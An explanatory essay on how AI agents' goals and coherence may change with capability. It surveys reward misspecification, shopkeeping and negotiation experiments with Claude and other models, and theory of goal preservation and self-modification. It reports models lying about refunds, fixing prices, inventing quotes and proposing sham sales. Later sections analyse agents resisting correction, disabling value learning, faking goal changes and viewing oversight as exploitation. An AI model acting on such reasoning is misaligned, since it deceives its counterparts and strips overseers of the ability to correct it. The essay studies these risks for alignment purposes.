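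Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which differs from what most people mean by incoherence. A larger model can have higher error-incoherence than a smaller one even though its answers vary less. Suppose the small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 25%. If the larger model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, its total error is 0.05 and its error-incoherence is 80%.

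The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects to the measure for this reason, noting that a rock would count as extremely coherent. It also points out that error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions in another model family, Gemma 3. A reply on behalf of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The study is good evidence that models fail less predictably on long tasks. But it measures mistakes on tasks with a known right answer, not preferences, so it isn't evidence that smarter models have less coherent preferences.

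### A mismatch that was there all along

If an archer aims at the wrong target and is a poor shot, his arrows land all over the field and some hit the right target by luck. As he improves, they all land in the wrong one. He was aiming at it from the beginning, but someone watching only the right target might think he had switched targets.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, produced this effect with agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. In four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game), they trained agents on a stated reward that differed from the one they intended. They tried nine mismatches and varied the agents' capability, mainly by making their networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the intended reward, and in four of those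 the drop was abrupt.

In one case, the agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed. Suppose there are nine cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it joins, the nine slow down from 30 metres a second to 27 and the tenth travels at 20, for an average of 26.3. If it stays stopped on the slip road, the average is (9 × 30 + 0)/10 = 27. Smaller agents let the car join. Larger ones stopped it, which increased their reward but meant that the car would never complete its journey.

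The designers gave the small agent and the large one the same reward. If we assume that both agents wanted what the designers rewarded, the large agent had a better plan for the same goal. A developer who had tested only the small agent would have thought its goal was fine. A graph of performance on the intended reward wouldn't have given much warning either, because performance could hold steady and then suddenly collapse.

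The small and large agents in this comparison learned separately, so it doesn't show how a single agent changes as it improves. Pan and colleagues came closer to showing this when they trained agents in the video game for longer. At first, the stated and intended rewards rose together. With more training, the stated reward kept rising but the intended reward fell.

More capability didn't always make things worse. In another version of the same game, the designers rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although they wanted a high score. Larger agents generally flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points. Whether capability exposes a mismatch depends on whether a stronger agent can find a way to earn the stated reward at the expense of the intended one.

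Hägele and colleagues expect the same problem in more advanced systems. As a model improves, its random errors and its failures to pursue the training goal should both shrink, but extra skill does nothing to close the gap between the goal its developers trained it on and the one they intended. Hägele and colleagues did not test this argument, since their experiments used tasks where they believed the stated goal was the right one. Their findings don't conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, because a more capable system can make fewer but less predictable mistakes when its goal is right and still do more harm when its goal is wrong.

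## Are more capable AI agents harder to exploit?

The models in these studies answered questions or did set tasks, and nobody was trying to cheat them. In 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get it to misbehave.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which included "Your task is to generate profits". According to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*, Claudius started with $1,000 and had less than $800 a month later.

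The largest single loss came from metal cubes. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then asked for cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching them and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a cube. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

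The employees exploited Claudius's false beliefs when they bought the cubes, because it hadn't checked what the cubes cost. The discounts are harder to explain this way. An employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

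### A better shopkeeper with better tools

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius became much better at finding suppliers and setting profitable prices, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared.

But Anthropic changed almost everything else too. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, which might have been enough to stop Sonnet 3.7 from selling cubes at a loss. It could collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. The employees were also getting tired of asking for deals. We can't tell from the shop's results how much of the improvement came from the better models.

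Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, an AI agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item rather than part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour.

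Customers could still get the better models to agree to bad ideas:

- An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Seymour loved the idea and suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the price moved. It dropped the plan only when another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.
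- When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.
- During a vote on a name for the supervisor, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed it, and then announced that Mihir himself was the new chief executive.

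Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop, and they found ways to get things for free.

### A wish to please

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, Claudius may have been an agent that was fairly good at pleasing customers and had also been told to make money, rather than one that was bad at making a profit.

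Suppose Claudius values each dollar of profit at 1 and each pleased customer at 6. A customer asks for $5 off, and Claudius agrees. A smarter version foresees that 20 colleagues will hear about the discount and ask for the same. It would lose $100 by pleasing them all, but it values their pleasure at 120, so it still agrees. To make it refuse, someone would have to lower the value it places on pleasing a customer below 5, which would change the balance of its values.

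The shopkeeper might refuse to give discounts even if it cares as much as before about pleasing people. If it looks far enough ahead, it may see that the discounts will bankrupt the shop and leave it unable to please anyone. So its refusal could come from a better plan for pleasing people or from caring less about pleasing them.

How the shopkeeper treats honest customers may help separate these explanations. If it still wants to please people but has become better at spotting tricks, it should refuse the tricksters and stay generous to everyone else. If it cares less about pleasing people, it should become less generous to both. In phase two, discounts fell while refunds and credits rose, which looks more like a shopkeeper that still wants to please people but does it in a different way. This is weak evidence, because Seymour approved the refunds and we don't know how many customers deserved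 them.

### Stronger and weaker agents in the same market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a cleaner comparison. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend. Agents then traded the employees' belongings without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

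Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. Each employee's agent kept the same instructions in all four versions.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
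| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Only the effect on the chance of selling has a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. The price effects are substantial, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. The estimates of these effects may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic could compare prices only for deals that the agents chose to make, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

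Opus could have sold for more than Haiku because of a stronger desire for a good price or more skill at getting one. In one example, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold the same one for $35. Opus's opening price was $60, and several buyers bid it up. Haiku's was $40, and a buyer negotiated it down. The opening prices already differed by $20, so a wish to please the buyer probably doesn't explain most of the $30 gap. Haiku seems to have misjudged what the ruby could fetch.

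Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't make up for a weaker model. Some employees gave this instruction, but their agents didn't pay less, and they didn't sell for significantly more once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices these employees had asked for. This suggests that an agent's skill mattered more than whether it was told to be aggressive, though Anthropic didn't assign the aggressive instructions at random.

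The employees didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That difference could easily be chance, but with so few people, the comparison could also miss a real preference for Opus.

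These ratings came from the people the agents represented, not from the agents. They show that someone can be worse off without realising it when a weaker agent acts for them, but not whether Haiku would have recognised a bad deal or would have refused it after more thought.

### Accepting a contract that loses money

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 simulated negotiations between a supplier and a shop. The agents bargained over how many units the shop would buy and the total price. All had instructions to reject any contract on which they expected to lose money.

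When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 19.2% of negotiations in the weakest group of models ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and none in the strongest. Nearly all these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that didn't reason before answering.

The calculation is harder for the buyer than for the supplier. Suppose a shop expects demand of about 40 units, give or take 10, and can sell each for $60. If it orders 40, it might expect to take in $2,400 and agree to pay $2,300. But some days it will have unsold stock, and on others it will run out and miss sales, so on average it will sell only 36 units, take in about $2,160 and lose $140. A supplier whose units cost $30 each only has to check that the payment is more than $1,200.

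The reason an agent accepts a losing deal matters for judging what it wanted, though Liang and Xu say it makes no practical difference whether the agent miscalculated, failed to check or ignored its instructions. An agent that miscalculates can have the same aim as a more capable one, while an agent that knowingly accepts a loss may care more about reaching agreement. GPT-4o-mini made almost all its losing deals as the buyer, the role with the harder calculation, which suggests bad arithmetic. Qwen2.5-14B lost money about equally often in both roles, even though the supplier only had to multiply and compare, so mistakes in the buyer's calculation can't fully explain its losses.

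An agent can avoid a loss and still get a bad deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini both as buyer and as seller. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the total profit, and when they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3%. But Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% as a seller against the strongest models from the other two companies, even though it never accepted a losing contract. Liang and Xu can't say what in the companies' training causes such differences.

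The researchers also told the agents how patient to be. Impatient agents were told to value profit in the next round at 40% of profit now, and patient agents at 90%. In the contests between the two OpenAI models, the buyer got about 67% of the profit when it was the patient one and about 26% when the seller was. Changing which agent was patient made a bigger difference than replacing the weaker model with the stronger one. An observer who saw only that an agent accepted poor terms could easily blame its ability when the cause was impatience.

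An agent can also understand the other side and still bargain badly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models could mostly work out their opponent's preferences but didn't use this information to plan concessions over several rounds. Instead, they tended to accommodate the latest offer. Giving them a template for proposing exchanges made their offers clearer but no more effective. A model that learned to plan its concessions would get better terms without changing its values.

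### Fraud in a simulated year of business

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) exposed agents to deliberate fraud, which was absent from *Project Deal* and the contract negotiations. Eighteen models with the same task and tools ran online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were fraudulent. Some charged inflated prices, while others delivered only 60–70% of an order or sent defective goods.

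| Model | Final assets (thousand ¥) | Share of spending that went to fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 5.4% |
| GLM 5.2, high effort | 301 | 2.0% |
| GLM 5.2, maximum effort | 115 | 19.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but was among the worst at avoiding fraud. 31.7% of its approaches to fraudulent suppliers led to orders, compared with 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that only wants to end the year rich may still do better to buy quickly and accept some fraud. If a supplier delivers only 65 of the 100 units a shop paid for, each unit costs 54% more than it should, but a shop that charges double the normal cost still makes a profit. Similarly, an AI might sensibly leave a circular preference alone if few people are likely to exploit it.

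GLM 5.2 did much worse with more effort, which suggests that more thinking doesn't always protect an agent. But each model had only five runs, and for 15 of the 18 models, the share lost to fraud varied between runs by more than its average. The share fell with every new version of Qwen, from 20.1% to 6.1%, though Fan and colleagues mostly work for the team that makes Qwen.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) tested newer models as managers of a coffee roaster that traded with five other AI-run firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an average profit of $15,925 over 90 simulated days and GPT-6 Astra made $14,369. Claude Opus 5.5 made only $5,577, although it cost nearly four times as much to run as Sonnet. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210. The best models sold at higher prices, and Sonnet also bought its beans far more cheaply. Every model was told to maximise profit, so the best ones seem to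 have pursued the same aim more effectively.

In a second experiment, Sugiura and colleagues gave two competing roasters a revenue target, and GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell goods to each other at inflated prices. If each sells the other $1,000 of coffee, both can report $1,000 more revenue though neither has gained anything. Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, while other models often accepted. The scheme would have helped Sonnet meet its target, and Astra was nearly as good as Sonnet at running the business. So the difference here probably lies in what each model is willing to do, not in how well it reasons.

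### Tougher with everyone

Andon Labs, which helped run the office shop, also tests models on a simulated vending business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the models face dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds, and are scored on how much money they have after a year.

Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that earlier Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often, but it also performed worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, still places its overall capability about midway between Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos. But Anthropic found it somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against instructions attackers hide in text the model reads. It also lost more money to fraud than Opus 4.7 in the online shops.

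Opus 4.8 may have scored poorly because the training that made it more honest also made it more trusting. The length of its reasoning could also explain the score. At maximum effort, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of events more than twice as often and could have lost useful details about whom it was dealing with.

The improvement in conduct didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the next model, Claude Fable 5, a step back towards the earlier ones. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to push down suppliers' prices and broke 11 truces with its rivals. It paid its customers a total of $8.54 across six runs.

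Claudius gave away tungsten cubes, while Opus 5 refunded its customers almost nothing. A model that had only become better at spotting tricks should still have refunded customers with faulty goods. So Opus 5 either cared less than Claudius about pleasing customers or gave more weight to its instructions to make money. We can't attribute this difference to Opus 5's greater intelligence, because Anthropic had also trained it differently. Its customers were also simulated, and a model may treat them worse than real people in an office.

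## Would an agent keep its values as it becomes smarter, and could developers steer the process?

Anthropic chose how to train Claude Opus 5. If an agent could instead choose what its own next version would be like, it would have a reason to keep its values the same, because the next version would act on whatever values it had. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would therefore protect their goals from modification, a tendency called goal preservation.

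*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would work against its original goal, so while it still loves books, it has a strong reason to avoid being persuaded. The agent should be cautious about even a slight change of goal, because it would act on the new goal for the rest of its existence.

Bostrom makes the same argument but limits it to final goals. A book lover will switch from auctions to second-hand shops if the shops are cheaper, because that changes only how they get books. Bostrom also thinks that keeping its goals may matter more to a software agent than surviving. A program whose goal is for someone to collect books loses little if its owner deletes one copy, as long as another copy keeps pursuing that goal.

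The argument assumes that the agent foresees the change, judges it by its present values and can prevent it. A man who takes up gambling to pass the time may not foresee that in a year he will care about little else. Someone who only wants to feel satisfied might gladly take a pill that makes him love his dull job. And a child can't do much about how her parents raise her, even if she can guess what sort of adult they want her to become.

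Current AI systems are in much the same position as the child. According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they understand the numbers inside them no better than we understand our own neurons, so they can't remake themselves as they please. The page predicts that this will change as they get smarter. Omohundro doubts that designers could then stop them from changing themselves. If a system felt sick at the thought of editing its own code, for example, it might build another program to do the editing.

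The argument also rests on the assumption that the agent has a definite goal to keep. Omohundro notes that designers may leave a system's first goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, and he expects the system to clarify them so that later versions will serve them. But if the goals are vague or conflict, clarifying them may mean choosing between them. The candidate with three job contracts, for example, had no ranking to preserve. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are, and that some people might want to change their goals to make them more consistent.

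### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent acts on the world and picks the policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent assigns each step a value between 0 and 1, and multiplies the value of a step *n* steps away by γⁿ, where γ is below 1. If γ is 0.9, the highest total it can expect is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

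One of their agents plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. Suppose it expects to earn 0.5 a step if it keeps trying to win, but only 0.1 a step if it stops caring about its moves. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

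| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have then | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. It then has no reason to play chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that changing its goal would change its moves, so it has no reason to type the command or avoid it, and might ruin its goal by accident. The realistic agent foresees that the command would make it play badly, which it doesn't want, so it doesn't type it.

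Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent starts by choosing perfectly in the realistic way, every policy it later gives itself will serve the original goal equally well in the situations it reaches. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. Omohundro's argument makes both of these assumptions. Its third assumption, that the agent can prevent the change, holds in the model because nobody else can alter the agent. The theorem therefore doesn't cover training, in which developers alter the system.

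"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers made a mistake when they wrote the goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted it to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning. Suppose a cleaning robot starts out wanting tidy rooms and is supposed to learn what its owner likes. If it learned that the owner likes some clutter, it would tidy less, which is bad by its present goal. So it has a reason to switch off the part of itself that could learn this.

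### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt's theorem is about an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine four ways an agent could fall short of this. They let the agent run and modify itself for a while, then compare the value it can expect from that point on with the value it could have had. They measure both by the original goal and don't discount later losses.

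The table applies their formulas to an agent whose future can be worth at most 10. The letter ε stands for the size of the error.

| Imperfection | Error in this example | Most the agent can lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't always choose the best action | Its choices cost it up to 0.01, as valued at the start | ε/γⁿ after *n* steps, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at first, 10 after 66 steps |
| Has a slightly wrong utility function | Each step's value is off by up to 0.01 | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
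| Has slightly wrong beliefs | Its probabilities are off by up to 0.01 | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Is too impatient | It uses 0.8 for γ when 0.9 is right | Depends on both values of γ | About 4.4 |

Impatience can cause large losses. An agent with γ = 0.8 would rather have four good steps followed by nothing than wait four steps for an endless run of good ones. But this loss doesn't grow over time, and neither do the losses from wrong beliefs or a wrong utility function. An agent with only these faults always makes the best choice given its beliefs, utility function and impatience, so it never accepts a successor it considers even slightly worse.

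Imperfect choosing is different, because the agent discounts later losses. When γ is 0.9, a loss 66 steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its size. The agent could hand over to a successor that will do everything wrong from step 66 on. At the start, this choice would be less than 0.01 worse than the best one, but after 66 steps the agent could expect no further utility.

The largest possible loss grows exponentially, from about 0.1 after 22 steps to about 1 after 44, so making the agent more precise helps surprisingly little. If its errors were ten times smaller, the point at which it could lose everything would only move from step 66 to step 88. Caring more about the future helps much more. With γ = 0.99 and the original error, the agent couldn't lose everything until about step 917.

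These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no human can correct it. They leave open whether an agent that knew how imprecise it was would be more reluctant to modify itself, though its thinking about this would be imprecise too. A loss by their measure also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's values have changed, since the modified agent could want the same things but be worse at getting them.

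Still, the result suggests that an agent may be least able to protect its values while its abilities are limited. It makes more mistakes and foresees less, so it may accept a change without realising where it leads. Once it is more capable, it can protect its values much better, but it will protect the ones it has by then, which may differ from those it started with.

The theorem doesn't prove this, because it keeps the size of the agent's errors fixed and doesn't model an agent that improves. Everitt and colleagues point out that limited agents also have fewer ways to modify themselves. But people can still modify them. An AI that is too weak to protect its values from accidents is also too weak to stop developers who want to correct them.

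### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Even a perfectly rational agent will sometimes change its goals on purpose. Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. It might also change its goals because it has a goal about them, like someone who wants to become more compassionate. The exception with the widest consequences arises when others can see an agent's goals.

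*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that cover most of these cases: the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly observe its goal. Keeping the old goal and acting as if it had the new one won't help the agent against a villain who can scan its mind and will shoot unless the goal itself changes.

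The preprint of the paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, works through several less dramatic examples:

- An AI offers Alice a reward for treating it well. Once she has done so, it would gain nothing by paying her, so she doesn't believe the offer. If it visibly makes itself hate breaking promises, she will.
- Two agents have to agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents give themselves this preference, neither gets anything.
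- A paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies make lots of green paperclips to hurt it, which is just what it wanted before the change.

An agent wouldn't want to make itself completely honest, though. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid just the fields if he can't tell which it is. If he knows that the agent can't lie, he will take its silence as a sign of weakness. Suppose the agent loses 10 points if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. An honest agent then loses 5 points on average, while a known liar always loses 2.

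In the first three examples, the agent's values actually change, partly because it is intelligent enough to foresee how others will respond. Miller and colleagues therefore reject what they call strong orthogonality, the claim that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. For instance, an AI far more powerful than everyone around it wouldn't need to change its goal to please anyone.

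They don't count an AI's tampering with its own internal score as a change of goal. In their view, the AI wanted a high score all along, and we were wrong to think it wanted whatever the score measured. By this reasoning, the hedonistic chess player reveals a value it already had when it types the command, even though its code now contains a different utility function.

Several strategic changes in a row can ruin an agent's original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally so that they can trust each other. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. Say that war would leave 40 million of each, while giving in would produce 100 million thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared goal, war is worth (40 + 40)/2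 = 40 and giving in is worth (0 + 100)/2 = 50, so they give in.

The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, and it agreed to every change to its goal. When it first changed its goal, it could have prevented this by also making itself refuse any later goal that was worse for paperclips.

An agent would often do even better by only pretending to change, or by hiding a mechanism that later restores its old goal. Other agents know this and will want proof that the change is real. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many AIs to make their goals easy for others to verify. But an AI will make its goals verifiable only if it can't get the same benefits by deception, so developers shouldn't trust an AI's claim to have changed if they can't inspect the change.

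### Agents that don't mind being changed

Developers might prefer an agent that neither resists correction nor tries to bring it about. Such an agent is hard to design because an agent that is still learning its values already has some, and they affect what it wants to learn.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance it should bake cakes and a 50% chance it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which is right, and it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would go out of its way to ask.

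A sensible agent wouldn't treat its beliefs like this. If you know that tomorrow's newspaper will convince you that a bank has failed, you should believe it today. Armstrong wants the same rule for values, so that an agent that can predict how its values will change has to change them already. But he isn't sure how to build such an agent, so he also proposes a cruder method that compensates the agent for whatever it would lose by changing. When its utility function changes from *u* to *v*, its score becomes:

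new score = *v* − (what it expects from *v*) + (what it would have expected from *u*)

Suppose the agent can expect 50 if it keeps *u*. If it expects 80 from *v*, compensation brings its total after the change to 80 − 80 + 50 = 50. If it expects only 20 from *v*, the total is 20 − 20 + 50 = 50. It therefore has no reason to block the change, speed it up or steer it towards an easier goal. It wholeheartedly pursues *u* until the change and *v* afterwards. The compensation applies only to changes its designers have provided for, so the agent can still resist anyone else who tries to change its values.

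The method has some strange effects. A gardening robot due to become a librarian tomorrow will burn down the library today to save one rose, because it doesn't yet care about books and won't lose anything by starting to care about them. Armstrong adds that such an agent may have no reason to keep the mechanism that updates its values, and could create helpers that lack it. This problem would probably get worse as the agent became more capable and found more ways to build helpers. Even if the method works perfectly, the developers still have to decide what *v* should be.

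### Would a smarter system fix its own flaws?

Some people hope that AI systems will do much of this work themselves, because a smarter system might notice where its values conflict or depend on mistakes, and correct them. Suppose training has taught an assistant both to help people and to flatter them. A weak version mistakes praise for help, so it praises a novelist's bad manuscript. A stronger version predicts that publishers will reject the manuscript, so it gives honest criticism. Its developers get the behaviour they wanted without writing a rule against flattery.

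Omohundro gives one reason to expect a lot of self-correction. Competitors only put pressure on weaknesses they are currently exploiting, but an AI that can examine its own structure can look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. He expects it to remove all of them if this doesn't take too many resources. But Bostrom's agent with no clever bookmakers to fear would have little reason to remove them.

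*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs will fix what they see as flaws, but will judge what counts as a flaw by their own standards. The assistant stopped flattering the novelist because it cared more about helping him than about pleasing him. If it had cared more about pleasing him, it would have seen its occasional honest criticism as the flaw and stopped that instead. That would also have made it more consistent, but not a better assistant.

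The page gives the example of an AI with one drive that leads it to feed users' delusions and another that leads it to make things up. If these drives conflict, the AI will use its other drives to settle the conflict, and those may be just as strange. It probably won't decide to start caring about human welfare, because an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to start. Reflection could even remove a good value the AI already has. An AI with something like human curiosity might decide to stop being curious and instead calculate how useful each piece of information is.

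This is a convincing reply to anyone who expects intelligence to create good values from nothing, but it is less convincing for an AI that already has some good values mixed with bad habits. The page claims that AIs by default lack all the motives that humans share, but this isn't obviously true of a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing. If it isn't true, the result will depend on which of the system's values guide its reflection. Developers can't assume that these will be the values it states in a questionnaire, since language models' stated preferences made almost no difference to how well they worked.

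Some people have suggested tricking an AI into becoming good. The AI would have strange goals but falsely believe that it wanted a wonderful future for humanity, and it would rebuild itself to fit this belief. One critique calls the idea fairly foolish, because turning alien goals into ones that suit humans is very hard, and an AI that could do it reliably could probably also tell that it was being fooled.

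Developers can also change a system's preferences directly by training it, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their simulated citizens' assembly. They would rely on capability gains instead mainly if they couldn't say exactly what they wanted and hoped a smarter system would work it out, as in coherent extrapolated volition. But then they would also find it hard to tell whether the system had worked it out correctly.

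Developers can combine the two methods by training good values first and capability afterwards, provided the later training preserves those values. The vending tests are a reason for caution. Claude Fable 5 behaved worse in some ways than Claude Opus 4.8, though greater capability may not have been the cause.

### When training looks like exploitation

An AI that learns to recognize exploitation might start to see its own training or supervision as exploitation. Omohundro says a system is exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. An agent that has learned to apply this test to offers like the dean's could also apply it to its developers, who know more than it does, set the terms while it was weak, and benefit from the result. If they change its goals, it becomes less likely to achieve its present ones, and it may get nothing it currently values in return.

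Whether the agent reaches this conclusion depends on what it wants. A man who wants to stop drinking may pay a clinic to keep him away from alcohol without thinking that the clinic is exploiting him. An AI that wants someone to correct its mistakes has a similar reason to welcome oversight, but an AI that only wants paperclips does not. If the paperclip maximiser cooperated while it was weak but objects once it is smarter, it has noticed a conflict with its developers that was there from the beginning, and its values haven't changed. Larger language models objected more to having their preferences flipped, but that is at most an ambiguous early sign of this pattern.

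An AI could also learn to distrust its developers by mistake. Suppose they want it to resist fraud, so they reward it whenever it refuses a deal that benefits the other side at its expense. It may learn to recognise fraud, or it may learn to be suspicious of anyone who asks it to give something up. Either lesson would lead it to refuse fraudsters, but the second could also lead it to resist a supervisor who asks it to stop working. Developers would therefore have to include plenty of training cases where it should give way, and check that it can distinguish them from fraud.

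The AI might also be right to call its situation exploitation if it has moral status and its makers gave it desires that mainly suit them, as with the servants that Schwitzgebel and Garza describe. Training it never to think so would make it easier to control but wouldn't make its situation fairer.

### What developers would need

Developers could improve an AI's values by making it smarter only if it already had the value they want. Suppose a house dealer gets better at predicting what buyers will do. He will turn away a buyer who plans to demolish the house only if he objects to demolition. Otherwise, better predictions will just help him charge that buyer more. Tests of the AI before it becomes smarter may not show whether it has the value developers want.

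Developers would also need to predict how the system will resolve conflicts between its preferences when several resolutions are possible. They could control the order in which it notices the conflicts, but they would have to know about the conflicts before the system did. They would also be choosing the result themselves rather than letting intelligence reveal it.

Finally, developers would need to increase the agent's capability in small steps and check its values after each one. Suppose each upgrade has a 1% chance of spoiling a value. After 100 upgrades without checks, the value has a 37% chance of surviving (0.99¹⁰⁰). If checks catch nine out of ten bad upgrades and the developers undo them, the chance rises to about 90%. This assumes the checks fail independently. If they share a blind spot, the same fault could get through every time.

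Even if developers make an agent smarter in small steps, its performance can collapse without warning, as it sometimes did in Pan and colleagues' simulations. It also isn't enough for each version to approve of the next, since the paperclip maximiser approved of every change that led it to hate paperclips. Developers should keep a copy of the original and compare each new version with it as well as with the previous version.

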